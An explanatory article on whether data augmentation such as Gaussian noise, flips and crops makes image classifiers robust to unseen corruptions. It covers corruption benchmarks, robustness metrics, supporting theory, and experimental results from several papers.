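# Data augmentation and out-of-distribution generalisation: does training on noise, rotation and rescaling protect against unseen corruptions?

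## What are data augmentation and unseen corruptions, and how is robustness to them tested?

Data augmentation means training a machine-learning model on randomly altered copies of its training examples while leaving the labels unchanged. Images can be mirrored, cropped, rotated or given added noise, for example, and most image classifiers are trained with at least a few such alterations. The technique goes back to the mid-1990s, when neural networks were starting to need more labelled images than were available, and its original purpose was to raise accuracy on ordinary test images. Researchers now hope it also makes classifiers robust, meaning that they stay accurate on images that differ from the training images in ways the training never simulated, such as images taken in fog or with a cheap camera sensor.

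An image classifier is a function *f* that takes the pixel values *x* of an image and returns one label from a fixed list. Its developers fit the function to a training set of labelled images, then count its mistakes on a separate test set. Most research on robustness uses CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten classes, each image 32 by 32 pixels. ImageNet has about 1.2 million larger images in 1,000 classes.

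A test score is informative only under an assumption, which Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, write out formally. Labelled images (*x*, *y*) come from a single distribution *D*, and the quantity of interest is the error rate over all of *D*:

$$L_D(f) = P_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[f(x) \neq y]$$

*D* is unknown, so researchers estimate the error on it from a finite sample. Recht and colleagues tested this estimate by building new versions of the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test sets. For ImageNet, they went back to the photo-sharing site Flickr, took pictures from a similar period and repeated the original labelling procedure. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10; the best ImageNet model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%. Sampling error is about one point for a test set of this size, so chance cannot explain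 the drop. Over-tuning to the old test images is also an unlikely explanation, because the ranking of the models barely changed. The new images were probably a little harder, which means that *D* had changed despite a careful effort to keep it the same.

Deliberately distorting images increases classification error far more. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) reports that classifiers of the time had an error rate of 22% on the usual ImageNet test set and 64% on distorted versions of the same images.

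### What augmentation does to an image

The classifier goes through the training set many times. Augmentation software applies a new random alteration to an image each time it is used, so the classifier rarely receives exactly the same pixels twice.

The simplest operation is the horizontal flip, which mirrors the image, usually with probability one half. Random crop and rescale can remove most of the image. The default version in PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, cuts out a rectangle covering 8% to 100% of the image's area, with an aspect ratio between 3/4 and 4/3, and resizes it to a fixed size. At 8%, a square crop from a 500 by 400 pixel photograph is about 126 pixels on each side. A picture of a dog may become a picture of an ear, still labelled "dog". Rotation turns the image by a random angle from a chosen range, for example 15 degrees either way, and fills the empty corners,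 often with black. Colour changes alter brightness, contrast, saturation or hue without moving any objects.

Gaussian noise augmentation adds a random number *εᵢ* to each pixel value *xᵢ*, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. With pixel values scaled between 0 and 1, the results are then clipped to that range. At σ = 0.1, about two-thirds of the values move by less than 0.1, or about 25 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The image is visibly grainy, but a person can still recognise most objects in it.

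All of these operations require the label to remain correct after the alteration. A mirrored cat is still a cat, but a handwritten 6 turned upside down is a 9, and a classifier trained to label it a 6 learns a mistake. When the label remains correct, the aim is invariance, which means that the model's output should not change when its input is transformed. Augmentation encourages invariance but does not guarantee it. Hendrycks and colleagues cite earlier findings that networks trained on shifted images remain highly sensitive to a shift of a single pixel.

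### Corruptions, synthetic shifts and natural shifts

A corruption is a distortion of a test image, such as noise, blur, fog or compression, that leaves its content recognisable. The same distortion can be used as an augmentation during training and as a corruption at test time. An unseen corruption is one that was not applied to the training images.

Whether a corruption is unseen depends on the model's training data as well as on the corruption. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that image collections scraped from the web already contain blurred photographs and JPEG artefacts. Training on them exposes a model to blur even if its developers never added any.

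Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, define corruption robustness as

$$E_{c\sim C}\left[P_{(x,y)\sim D}\,(f(c(x)) = y)\right]$$

Corruption robustness is a classifier's average accuracy on labelled images altered by corruptions *c* drawn from a set *C*. In principle, each corruption should be drawn as often as it occurs in the real world. The benchmark instead weights every type equally, and nobody has good figures for how often a deployed camera is affected by frost as opposed to motion blur. Adversarial robustness, which has a much larger literature, concerns the worst small perturbation that an attacker could craft against one particular classifier.

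*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes synthetic shifts, made by corrupting existing images with a program, from natural shifts, which use only unmodified images. Adding computed fog to ImageNet photographs creates a synthetic shift. ImageNetV2, the second ImageNet test set, and ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of objects in varied scenes, are natural shifts. With a synthetic shift, the experimenter knows exactly what changed and already has the right label from the clean photograph. A natural shift may change the lighting, scene composition and objects all at once, without a precise description of the changes, but it is much closer to what a classifier faces in use.

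Drenkow, Sani and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision*, found "robustness" used for everything from plain test accuracy to resistance against attack. They instead distinguish between unlikely draws from the original distribution and changes to the distribution itself. For a system that reads street signs in one country, a sign half covered by snow is an unlikely draw, whereas a move to another country, with other signs and another language, changes the distribution. This is a fair distinction about the world, but it matters less for a benchmark, because a test set in which every image is snowy differs in distribution from the training set however often it snows.

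### Inside ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C

Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C by applying 15 types of corruption, at five severities each, to the ImageNet validation images, which researchers usually use for testing. This produced 75 corrupted versions of the whole set. The types fall into four families, and each family has one extra corruption for validation (tuning a method before the real test).

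| Family | Test corruptions | Validation corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise | Speckle noise |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Spatter (rain or mud on the lens) |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG compression | Saturation |

Most of the programs imitate a physical cause. Gaussian noise can appear in low light, shot noise comes from the discrete nature of light, and impulse noise, which scatters extreme values over the image, can come from bit errors. Zoom blur occurs when the camera moves quickly towards an object. Brightness is in the weather family because it varies with daylight. Elastic transformation, which stretches or contracts small regions, differs from the others because it distorts geometry more than image quality.

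YAMLE, a Python library with an adapted copy of the original corruption programs, sets σ for Gaussian noise on large images to 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26 and 0.38 at the five severity levels. At the top severity, its contrast corruption shrinks every pixel's distance from the image's mean colour to a twentieth of the original. The highest settings are harsh, but the mildest are often barely noticeable.

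CIFAR-10-C applies the same 15 corruption types to the small CIFAR-10 test images. The official release, *CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019), stores the 10,000 test images once per severity, in order from one to five, which makes 50,000 images per corruption type. However, the same severity level does not mean the same corruption strength as in ImageNet-C. In the YAMLE code, Gaussian noise on images of CIFAR's size runs only from σ = 0.04 to σ = 0.10, so the strongest Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10-C is weaker per pixel than the second-mildest in ImageNet-C.

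Image compression can also affect comparisons on ImageNet-C. The dataset's images are stored as lightly compressed JPEG files, so an image with Gaussian noise also has slight JPEG compression. Some later researchers generate the corruptions in memory, without this compression. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) reports that this difference can change results, especially for corruptions with a lot of fine detail.

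### Mean corruption error

Corruptions differ in difficulty, and a plain average of error rates would let the hard ones dominate. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide by the errors of a reference model, AlexNet, an influential convolutional network from 2012. If *E*(*s*, *c*) is the share of images that a classifier gets wrong under corruption *c* at severity *s*, its Corruption Error is

$$CE_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E(s,c)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}(s,c)}$$

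The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of *CE* over the 15 corruption types, written as a percentage. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100 by definition.

Suppose an invented classifier makes errors of 40, 50, 65, 80 and 95% on Gaussian noise at the five severities, and of 25, 27, 30, 34 and 39% on brightness. The sums are 330 and 155. For the reference values, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, an earlier version of the same work, give AlexNet's average error as 88.6% on Gaussian noise and 56.5% on brightness, so its sums are 443 and 282.5. Then:

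- Gaussian noise: 330 / 443 = 74.5%
- Brightness: 155 / 282.5 = 54.9%
- Mean over the two: 64.7%

The full mCE averages fifteen such ratios instead of two. ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, scores 76.7 when trained only on clean ImageNet images.

A classifier can lower its mCE simply by being more accurate on all images, including clean ones. To separate robustness from general accuracy, Hendrycks and Dietterich also define a relative mCE, which subtracts each model's clean error before dividing. Suppose the invented classifier has a clean error of 24%, against AlexNet's 43.5%. Its average error on Gaussian noise is 66%, so noise adds 42 points. Noise adds 45.1 points to AlexNet's error, so the classifier's relative figure is 42/45.1, or 93%. The classifier's error under noise is about a quarter lower than AlexNet's, but nearly all of that difference comes from its lower clean error.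 Taori and colleagues later proposed a measure for the same purpose, called effective robustness, which is accuracy on shifted data beyond what clean accuracy predicts.

Researchers often report CIFAR-10-C results without dividing by AlexNet's error rates. Hendrycks and colleagues, for instance, average the raw error rates over severities and corruption types, so CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C scores are not on the same scale.

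### Keeping the test corruptions out of training

None of these scores measures robustness to unseen corruptions if the model was trained on the corruptions in the test. Mintun and colleagues point out that anyone who knows the test corruptions can apply them to the training images, and the model then easily adapts to the test distribution. They also found that a model needs very little exposure to a corruption to adapt to it. When they trained networks on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low until its share of the mixture had fallen almost to zero.

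The test corruptions must therefore be held out of training. The 2018 version of Hendrycks and Dietterich's paper ruled out training on any of the 75 corruptions. The 2019 version only discourages this, asks researchers to state clearly whether they did it, and expressly allows cropping, mirroring and other distortions such as uniform noise. *AugMix*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, follows the stricter rule. It starts from an existing list of augmentation operations, removes contrast, colour, brightness, sharpness and Cutout (which blanks out a square of the image), and uses no noise or blur.

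The rule against training on the test corruptions is meant to make the score measure robustness to unforeseen distortions. An engineer who expects foggy roads should train on fog, but the resulting accuracy on fog doesn't show how the model would handle a distortion nobody anticipated. The rule still allows training on uniform noise, which looks a lot like Gaussian noise, and Mintun and colleagues argue that excluding exact matches may not be enough. They also argue that the four validation corruptions resemble the test corruptions too closely to show how a method copes with unfamiliar ones.

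"Robust to unseen corruptions" can mean three different things. For a network trained with Gaussian noise at σ = 0.1, the unseen corruption might be Gaussian noise at σ = 0.38, which is the same corruption at a new strength. It might be shot noise, a related corruption with different statistics. Or it might be a shift unrelated to noise, such as fog or photographs from another country. Success at a new strength does not imply success on a related corruption, and a network can fail even at a new strength. Hendrycks and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which training on blurred images failed to help with other kinds of blur, or with blur at different settings.

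An mCE averages these cases into one number. A network trained on uniform noise, which the 2019 rule permits, could lower its mCE by six points by cutting its Corruption Error by 30 points on each of the three noise types, with no improvement on the other twelve corruptions.

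## Why can augmentation raise ordinary accuracy without raising robustness?

A classifier fitted to a finite training set learns accidental patterns along with real ones. For example, most of the dogs in the set might happen to face left. Augmentation raises clean accuracy largely by weakening these accidental patterns. After half the images are mirrored at random, the direction a dog faces no longer predicts the label. Fog is a different problem, because a classifier trained on unlimited clear photographs would have no accidental patterns left to remove and could still fail on foggy ones.

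### Averaging over equivalent images

*A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation* (Chen, Dobriban and Lee, 2019) works out the gain from augmenting with transformations such as flips and rotations. The transformations form a group *G*, a set in which every operation has an inverse and any two operations combine into another member of the set. All rotations of an image are one example. The orbit of an image is the set of versions that the group can produce from it. The key assumption is that a transformed image *gX* has exactly the same distribution as the original *X*, so that mirrored cats, for instance, appear as often as unmirrored ones.

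Let *L*(θ, *x*) be the loss, the penalty for a wrong or unsure answer, of a model with parameters θ on a labelled image *x*. Augmentation replaces it with the average loss over the orbit:

$$\bar{L}(\theta, x) = E_{g}\,[L(\theta, gx)]$$

Drawing a new random transformation at each pass approximates this average. Because *gX* and *X* have the same distribution, the averaging leaves the expected loss unchanged for every θ. What changes is the variance. For any numerical function *f* of an image, with orbit average *f̄*,

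$$\mathrm{Var}\,f(X) = \mathrm{Var}\,\bar{f}(X) + E_X\,[\mathrm{Var}_g\,f(gX)]$$

The last term measures how much *f* varies within an orbit, and averaging removes it. *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* (2020) restates this result by splitting the variance into within-orbit and across-orbit parts, of which only the across-orbit part remains after augmentation. The gain is therefore largest when the loss depends heavily on something irrelevant, such as which way the dog faces.

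Chen and colleagues give a simple example in which someone estimates the means of 100 quantities from one noisy measurement of each, knowing that reversing the order of the list does not change its distribution. The first and last quantities must then have the same mean, as must the second and second-to-last, and so on. Averaging each pair halves the variance, as doubling the data would, and in simulations the mean squared error fell from about 1 to about 0.5. Larger groups of symmetries can give larger gains. In a small two-layer network whose inputs can shift around a circle, the gain in statistical efficiency was about half the number of inputs, although that calculation relies on simplifications that no practical image classifier satisfies.

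None of this is a reason to expect better accuracy on corrupted images. Augmentation doesn't change the expected loss, so it doesn't change the best parameters, which the model would find with unlimited data. It brings the model closer to those parameters with fewer images. If the best parameters for clear photographs do badly in fog, getting closer to them won't make the model robust to fog.

This argument leaves out that a large neural network usually has many parameter settings that fit clear photographs about equally well but differ on foggy ones, and that augmentation can change which of them training finds. We can't tell from the variance formula whether the new setting will do better or worse in fog.

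Exact symmetry is also rare. Light usually comes from above, and mirrored writing is rare. Chen and colleagues show that under approximate symmetry, augmentation still reduces variance but adds a bias. Their bound on this bias grows with the Wasserstein distance between the original and transformed data, the smallest average distance the examples would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. When the bias outweighs the reduction in variance, accuracy falls even on clean data.

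Crops don't form a group because cropping has no inverse, but the variance result still applies to them if they leave the distribution unchanged. Chen and colleagues point out that added noise can't meet this condition because it always makes the distribution noisier. Gaussian noise augmentation therefore needs a separate explanation.

### Noise as a penalty on large weights

*Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (Bishop, 1995) gives one explanation. Regularisation adds a penalty to the training error to discourage overly complicated fits, and Tikhonov's version penalises functions that change too sharply. The equivalence is easiest to derive for linear regression, where the model predicts a target *y* as a weighted sum *w·x* of the inputs.

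Add independent noise *ε* to the inputs during training, with mean zero and variance σ² on each input. The expected squared error becomes

$$E[(y - w\cdot(x+\varepsilon))^2] = E[(y - w\cdot x)^2] - 2E[(y - w\cdot x)(w\cdot\varepsilon)] + E[(w\cdot\varepsilon)^2]$$

The middle term is zero because the noise averages to zero and is independent of *x* and *y*. In the last term the noise on different inputs is independent, so only the squares remain, and they add up to σ² times the sum of the squared weights. Hence

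$$E[(y - w\cdot(x+\varepsilon))^2] = E[(y - w\cdot x)^2] + \sigma^2\lVert w\rVert^2$$

Training with noise is the same as training without it and adding a penalty on large weights, a method called ridge regression. For a linear model, this holds at any noise level.

For a neural network Bishop assumes that the noise is small and expands the network's output in powers of it. The penalty then falls on the derivatives of the outputs *y*ₖ with respect to the inputs *x*ᵢ:

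$$\tilde{E} \approx E + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,E_x\left[\sum_k\sum_i\left(\frac{\partial y_k}{\partial x_i}\right)^2\right]$$

Here *E* is half the mean squared error. In a linear model the derivatives are the weights, so this agrees with the formula above. The expansion also produces a term with second derivatives, multiplied by the difference between the network's output and the target. Bishop shows that this term vanishes at the minimum, where a sufficiently flexible network outputs nearly the average target for each input. He derives a similar penalty for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. These results assume large data sets and weak noise, and noise strong enough to make a photograph visibly grainy may well be outside that range.

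The penalty improves clean accuracy when the unpenalised model would have fitted chance variation in the training set. Lin, Kaushik and colleagues (2022), in *The good, the bad and the ugly sides of data augmentation*, compare it with the effects of other augmentations in linear models. Gaussian noise acts as if it added the same variance to the data in every direction. Randomly masking parts of the input also changes the relative variance of the directions, which introduces a bias that can help or hurt. They find that such biases often do little damage in classification, because an output can be the wrong size and still fall on the right side of the boundary between two classes. Noise training can therefore make a classifier's outputs much less precise before it reduces clean accuracy.

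The left-hand side of the linear formula is also the expected error on *test* data with the same noise added. Noise training therefore finds the best linear model for the distortion it simulates. The formula includes no other distortion, so any protection against other distortions would be a by-product.

### An illustration with two inputs

Suppose a model predicts a quantity *y*, with mean zero and variance 1, from two measurements of it. The first, *x*₁, equals *y* plus noise of variance 0.5. The second, *x*₂, is more precise, with noise of variance 0.1. The two noises are independent of each other and of *y*. The example uses invented numbers and assumes unlimited training data.

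If training adds further noise of variance σ² to both inputs, the best weights solve

$$\begin{pmatrix}1.5+\sigma^2 & 1\\ 1 & 1.1+\sigma^2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}w_1\\ w_2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\ 1\end{pmatrix}$$

Without added noise the solution is (0.154, 0.769), so the model relies mostly on the precise measurement. With σ² = 0.5 it is (0.273, 0.455). The mean squared error on clean data is

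$$(1 - w_1 - w_2)^2 + 0.5\,w_1^2 + 0.1\,w_2^2$$

which gives 0.077 for the first model and 0.132 for the second. Test noise of variance *v* on input *i* adds *v* times the square of that input's weight.

| Test condition | Error, trained without noise | Error, trained with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.077 | 0.132 |
| Noise of variance 1 on *x*₂ | 0.669 | 0.339 |
| Noise of variance 1 on *x*₁ | 0.101 | 0.207 |
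| Both inputs halved | 0.308 | 0.419 |

Noise training halves the error when the test noise is in *x*₂ and doubles it when the noise is in *x*₁. The training noise made both inputs less reliable by the same amount, which narrowed the gap in quality between them, so the model came to rely less on *x*₂ and more on *x*₁. This shift protects against noise in *x*₂, but it accounts for about half of the rise in error from 0.101 to 0.207 when *x*₁ is noisy. The other half is error that noise training adds even on clean inputs.

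The last row roughly simulates a loss of contrast. The noise-trained model does worse there because its weights are smaller overall and its predictions were already too close to zero. Whether noise training improves robustness in this example depends entirely on which distortion the model is tested on. For images, the frequency content of a corruption matters in much the same way as the choice between *x*₁ and *x*₂ does here.

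The example assumes unlimited data, in which case noise training can only increase the clean error. The clean-accuracy gain that augmentation brings in practice comes from finite samples. If all the variables are normally distributed, ordinary least squares on *n* training examples has an average error of 0.077 × (1 + 2/(*n* − 3)). This is 0.154 with five examples, twice the best possible value, and 0.078 with 103. A mild penalty can remove part of the excess error, but with 103 examples there is almost none left to remove, while test noise on *x*₂ is still just as damaging.

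### How many images is an augmentation worth?

In real networks, too, augmentation can raise clean accuracy without raising robustness. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?*, measured how many extra training images augmentation is worth. They used CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10 and nearly 200,000 training images after cleaning. This let them compare training on part of the data with augmentation to training on more data without it.

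First they trained reference networks without augmentation on subsets of different sizes and fitted a curve *f*_ref that gives accuracy as a function of the number of images. A second curve, *f*_aug, gives accuracy with a particular augmentation. The number of extra images that the augmentation replaces at a training set of size *x* is

$$v(x) = f_{\text{ref}}^{-1}(f_{\text{aug}}(x)) - x$$

The gain from augmentation can be measured as the number of unaugmented images, beyond those already in use, that would be needed to reach the same accuracy.

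The table gives the results as multiples of the training data, for a ResNet-18 trained on 48,000 images. A value of 2 means the augmentation helped as much as doubling the data, and a value below 1 means it did harm. CIFAR-10 is a slight shift from CINIC-10 because its makers processed the images differently. The CIFAR-10-C column is an average over all corruption types at severity three.

| Augmentation | CINIC-10 (same distribution) | CIFAR-10 (slight shift) | CIFAR-10-C (corruptions) |
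|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal flips | 1.88 | 1.66 | 0.63 |
| Random crops | 2.59 | 1.91 | 0.67 |
| Flips and crops | 3.79 | 1.94 | 0.25 |
| Perspective changes | 2.50 | 4.34* | No amount suffices |
| Blur | 0.76 | 1.40 | No amount suffices |
| AugMix | 1.14 | 3.31 | No amount suffices |

\* Extrapolated beyond the largest reference training set.

Flips and crops, the most common augmentations for small images, raised clean accuracy as much as enlarging the training set from 48,000 to about 182,000 images. But networks trained with them did worse on corrupted images than networks trained without any augmentation. Blur lowered clean accuracy as much as discarding a quarter of the data would have, but it raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C above what the fitted curve predicts for any number of unaugmented images.

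Geiping and colleagues conclude that augmentation generally helps more on out-of-distribution data than on in-distribution data, because it broadens the range of training images. In their own results, this holds for blur and the mixed policies but not for flips and crops on CIFAR-10-C.

The figures in the last column are imprecise. More clean data hardly improves accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, so the reference curve is nearly flat and a tiny difference in accuracy becomes a huge difference in the number of images. Random colour changes, for example, were equivalent to between 3 and 191 times the data, or to more than any amount, depending only on how many altered copies of each image the training used. The 0.25 for flips and crops is also uncertain, since fixed sets of altered copies gave figures between 0.63 and 0.86. All of these are below 1, so the direction seems reliable, but the 0.25 doesn't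 mean that flips and crops remove three quarters of a network's robustness. "No amount suffices" is uncertain too, because it extrapolates from reference sets of at most 192,000 images.

Training on blur also doesn't test robustness to *unseen* corruptions, since CIFAR-10-C contains four kinds of blur. The perspective result is more surprising, because none of the fifteen corruptions changes the perspective. One possible explanation is that warping an image requires interpolating between pixels, which smooths the image slightly, so that perspective training is partly training on blur.

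How much an augmentation improves clean accuracy depends on the size of the training set, much as the theory predicts. With 50,000 training images, TrivialAugment, which applies a random operation from a list of 14 along with flips and crops, helped about as much as 100,000 extra images would have. Its advantage shrank quickly as the training set grew. The altered images don't quite match the real distribution, and with enough real data, that mismatch hurts accuracy more than the added variety helps. Horizontal flips gave a smaller benefit that lasted longer, up to about 350,000 images by extrapolation. Mirroring is plainly wrong for the handwritten digits in MNIST, where training on 48,000 images with random flips was only as accurate as training on about 19,000 without them.

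Invariance doesn't explain the whole gain in clean accuracy. Geiping and colleagues built networks whose output cannot change when the image is mirrored, and on small and medium training sets these did worse than an ordinary network trained with random flips. They argue that the randomness of augmentation steers training towards flat minima, where small changes in the parameters barely affect the loss. Researchers often associate such minima with better generalisation. Geiping and colleagues measured flatness as the average distance the parameters can move in a random direction before the loss reaches 1. This distance was 11.4 without augmentation, 16.3 with random flips and crops, and 20.1 with TrivialAugment added. But flips and crops lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10-C even though they produced flatter minima, so flatness of this kind can't be enough for robustness to corruptions.

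### Effective and relative robustness

Accuracy on shifted images, like mCE, can improve simply because a model is better at all images. Taori and colleagues illustrate this with two models. Model A has 80% accuracy on the standard test set and 75% on the shifted one, while Model B has 90% and 76%. B is one point more accurate under the shift, but they would call A more robust because its accuracy drops only five points between the two sets, compared with 14 for B.

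The size of the drop is not a fair measure either, because an ordinary model with 90% clean accuracy may lose fewer points than an ordinary model with 80%. Taori and colleagues therefore compare each model with what its clean accuracy predicts. Let acc₁(*f*) be the accuracy of model *f* on the standard test set and acc₂(*f*) its accuracy under the shift. The effective robustness of *f* is

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

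The baseline β is a curve fitted to models trained without any special robustness method. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, write it out as

$$\mathrm{logit}\,\beta(x) = w\,\mathrm{logit}(x) + b, \qquad \mathrm{logit}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

The logit stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where each further point is harder to gain. On this scale, the results of ordinary models fall close to a straight line for many shifts.

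An invented baseline with *w* = 1 and *b* = −0.8 predicts 64.2% accuracy under the shift for a model with 80% clean accuracy and 80.2% for a model with 90%. Model A then has an effective robustness of +10.8 points and model B has −4.2. A model on the baseline has an effective robustness of zero, however accurate it is. Taori and colleagues found that most of the models they tested were roughly on the baseline under natural shifts.

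Effective robustness has an obvious loophole: a method can raise it while making the model worse on both test sets, as long as clean accuracy falls far enough. Taori and colleagues therefore add a second measure. If *f′* is the model produced by applying a method to *f*, its relative robustness is

$$\tau(f') = \mathrm{acc}_2(f') - \mathrm{acc}_2(f)$$

If a method turned model B into model A, effective robustness would rise by 15 points, but relative robustness would be −1 point. Anyone deploying a model under the shift would be slightly better off without the method.

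Adversarial training, which trains a network on small perturbations chosen to fool it, gave an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on a test of small changes between neighbouring video frames. But the adversarially trained ResNet-50 models had an average relative robustness of −8.5 points on the same test. They had lost so much overall accuracy that being steadier between frames brought no practical gain.

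Relative robustness has the opposite weakness, because it counts in full any improvement that comes from higher clean accuracy, even though a larger network or more data might have produced the same improvement. Measuring it also requires a baseline model trained in the same way except for the method under study, and published models often lack one. Taori and colleagues conclude that a useful method should score positively on both measures.

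In Geiping and colleagues' experiment, τ and ρ would both be negative for flips and crops on CIFAR-10-C, since clean accuracy rose and corrupted accuracy fell. Both would be positive for blur. More typically, an augmentation that improves clean accuracy has a positive τ and a ρ near zero. The model moves up along the line, and a paper that reports only accuracy on the shifted images can present this as a gain in robustness.

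Effective robustness also depends on which test set counts as standard. Shi and colleagues compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs from Flickr, on a shifted test set, ImageNetV2. The YFCC models appeared more robust when they predicted ImageNetV2 accuracy from ImageNet accuracy, but the ImageNet models appeared more robust when they predicted it from accuracy on a test set drawn from YFCC. A model looks more robust whenever the standard test set is a poor match for its training data, because its score on that set is then too low, which makes its predicted accuracy on the shifted set too low as well.

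The proposed remedy is to predict out-of-distribution accuracy from accuracy on both test sets at once. On CIFAR-10.2, another replacement for the CIFAR-10 test set, this reduced the average effective robustness of ImageNet-trained models from 3.9 points to 0.6. The same problem could affect measurements of heavily augmented models. Clean images are slightly outside the training distribution of a network trained only on noisy ones, and some of its apparent effective robustness may come from this mismatch.

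### Do the two come apart during training?

*Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) examines when resistance to corruptions appears during training. It compares a network's internal features on clean images with its features on corrupted versions. In the layers nearest the input, the two sets of features were most alike early in training and then diverged. In deeper layers, the similarity fluctuated without a clear trend.

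During standard training, the network's fit to clean images keeps improving while its early layers become more sensitive to corruptions. But later layers can compensate for changes in earlier ones, so these measurements of parts of the network don't show whether the whole classifier becomes less robust as its clean accuracy rises.

Corruption robustness can change a great deal while clean accuracy barely changes. Yang and colleagues reset a network's early layers to a saved state from earlier in training, then updated them only very slowly. For a network trained with AugMix on ImageNet, clean accuracy fell from 76.1% to 74.1%, while the mean corruption error on ImageNet-C improved from 71.7 to 68.9. For a Wide ResNet-50 on a 100-class version of ImageNet, clean accuracy fell only from 85.6% to 85.3%, while the corruption error dropped from 88.3 to 71.8.

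However, the gain did not extend to ImageNet-C̄, a second set of corruptions from Mintun and colleagues, where the AugMix network's error rose from 74.0 to 75.1. Part of that rise would be expected from its lower clean accuracy.

The title's claim that robustness "emerges" early is less certain. In a related method, Yang and colleagues froze the early layers at different points, from epoch 0 to epoch 40 (an epoch is one pass through the training set), and then trained only the rest. Freezing earlier gave slightly better robustness. At epoch 0 the early layers still have their random starting values, so the benefit may come more from preventing those layers from adapting closely to clean images than from robust features learned early in training.

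## Does training on one kind of noise protect against other distortions?

Two papers co-authored by Matthias Bethge seem to give opposite answers. In the 2018 paper, networks trained on one kind of noise did little better than guessing on another kind. In the 2020 paper, a network trained on Gaussian noise improved on blur, frost and JPEG compression as well as on noise.

### Networks that failed on a new kind of noise

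Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, compared how well people and image classifiers recognise distorted photographs, then trained new classifiers on distorted images. They sorted part of ImageNet into 16 everyday classes such as dog, car and chair, so random guessing is right 6.25% of the time. People saw each image for a fifth of a second and clicked on one of the 16 classes.

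The classifiers were ResNet-50 networks trained from random starting weights. The nine training conditions were ordinary colour photographs, greyscale, low contrast, blur, high-pass filtering (which keeps only fine detail), phase noise (which shifts the wave patterns that make up an image), rotation, and two kinds of pixel noise. Uniform noise adds a random number between −*w* and *w* to each pixel. Salt-and-pepper noise, which ImageNet-C calls impulse noise, turns randomly chosen pixels black or white.

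Nine networks were trained on one condition each. Another nine were trained on uniform noise combined with each condition in turn, and the last two were trained on every condition except one of the two types of noise. The table gives their accuracy at an intermediate noise level.

| Test noise | Networks that trained on it | Networks that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, *w* = 0.35 | 71.5 to 89.8% (11 networks) | 6.0 to 11.0% (9 networks) |
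| Salt-and-pepper, 20% of pixels | 78.6 to 89.6% (3 networks) | 5.4 to 13.6% (17 networks) |

People scored 45.6% on the uniform noise, and every network trained on it easily beat that. But the two networks trained on everything except one noise reached only 11 to 14% on the missing one, even though the two noises look much alike to people. A network trained on the missing noise alone scored more than 70% on it.

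Training on a single distortion slightly improved performance on a few others but reduced it elsewhere. Networks trained on pairs of distortions did better on some they had not trained on, but they also trained for 200 epochs instead of 100, and Geirhos and colleagues suspect that the longer training explains most of the improvement. They concluded that adding distortions to the training data may not be enough to make networks robust to new ones.

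### A network that improved on blur, frost and compression

Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, fine-tuned a ResNet-50 that had been trained on clean ImageNet images. They added Gaussian noise to half of the images in each batch and left the rest clean. They then tested the model on the released, JPEG-compressed version of ImageNet-C.

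The table gives accuracy in percent. The last column leaves out Gaussian, shot and impulse noise.

| Training | Clean images | All 15 corruptions | 12 non-noise corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.1 | 39.2 | 42.3 |
| Gaussian noise, σ from 0.08 to 0.38 | 76.1 | 49.2 | 45.2 |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 75.9 | 49.4 | 47.1 |
| Adversarial noise, independent pixels | 76.0 | 51.1 | 47.7 |
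| Adversarial noise, neighbouring pixels linked | 76.1 | 50.4 | 47.0 |

With σ = 0.5, accuracy rose by 10.2 points over all 15 corruptions and by 4.8 points over the 12 that aren't noise. About three-fifths of the overall gain therefore came from three corruptions that are either the training noise itself or close relatives of it. The rest was transfer to other kinds of corruption. Accuracy rose from 27% to 38% on frosted-glass blur, from 45% to 55% on pixelation and from 53% to 62% on JPEG compression. It did not change on brightness or contrast, and it fell slightly on fog. Accuracy on clean images hardly fell.

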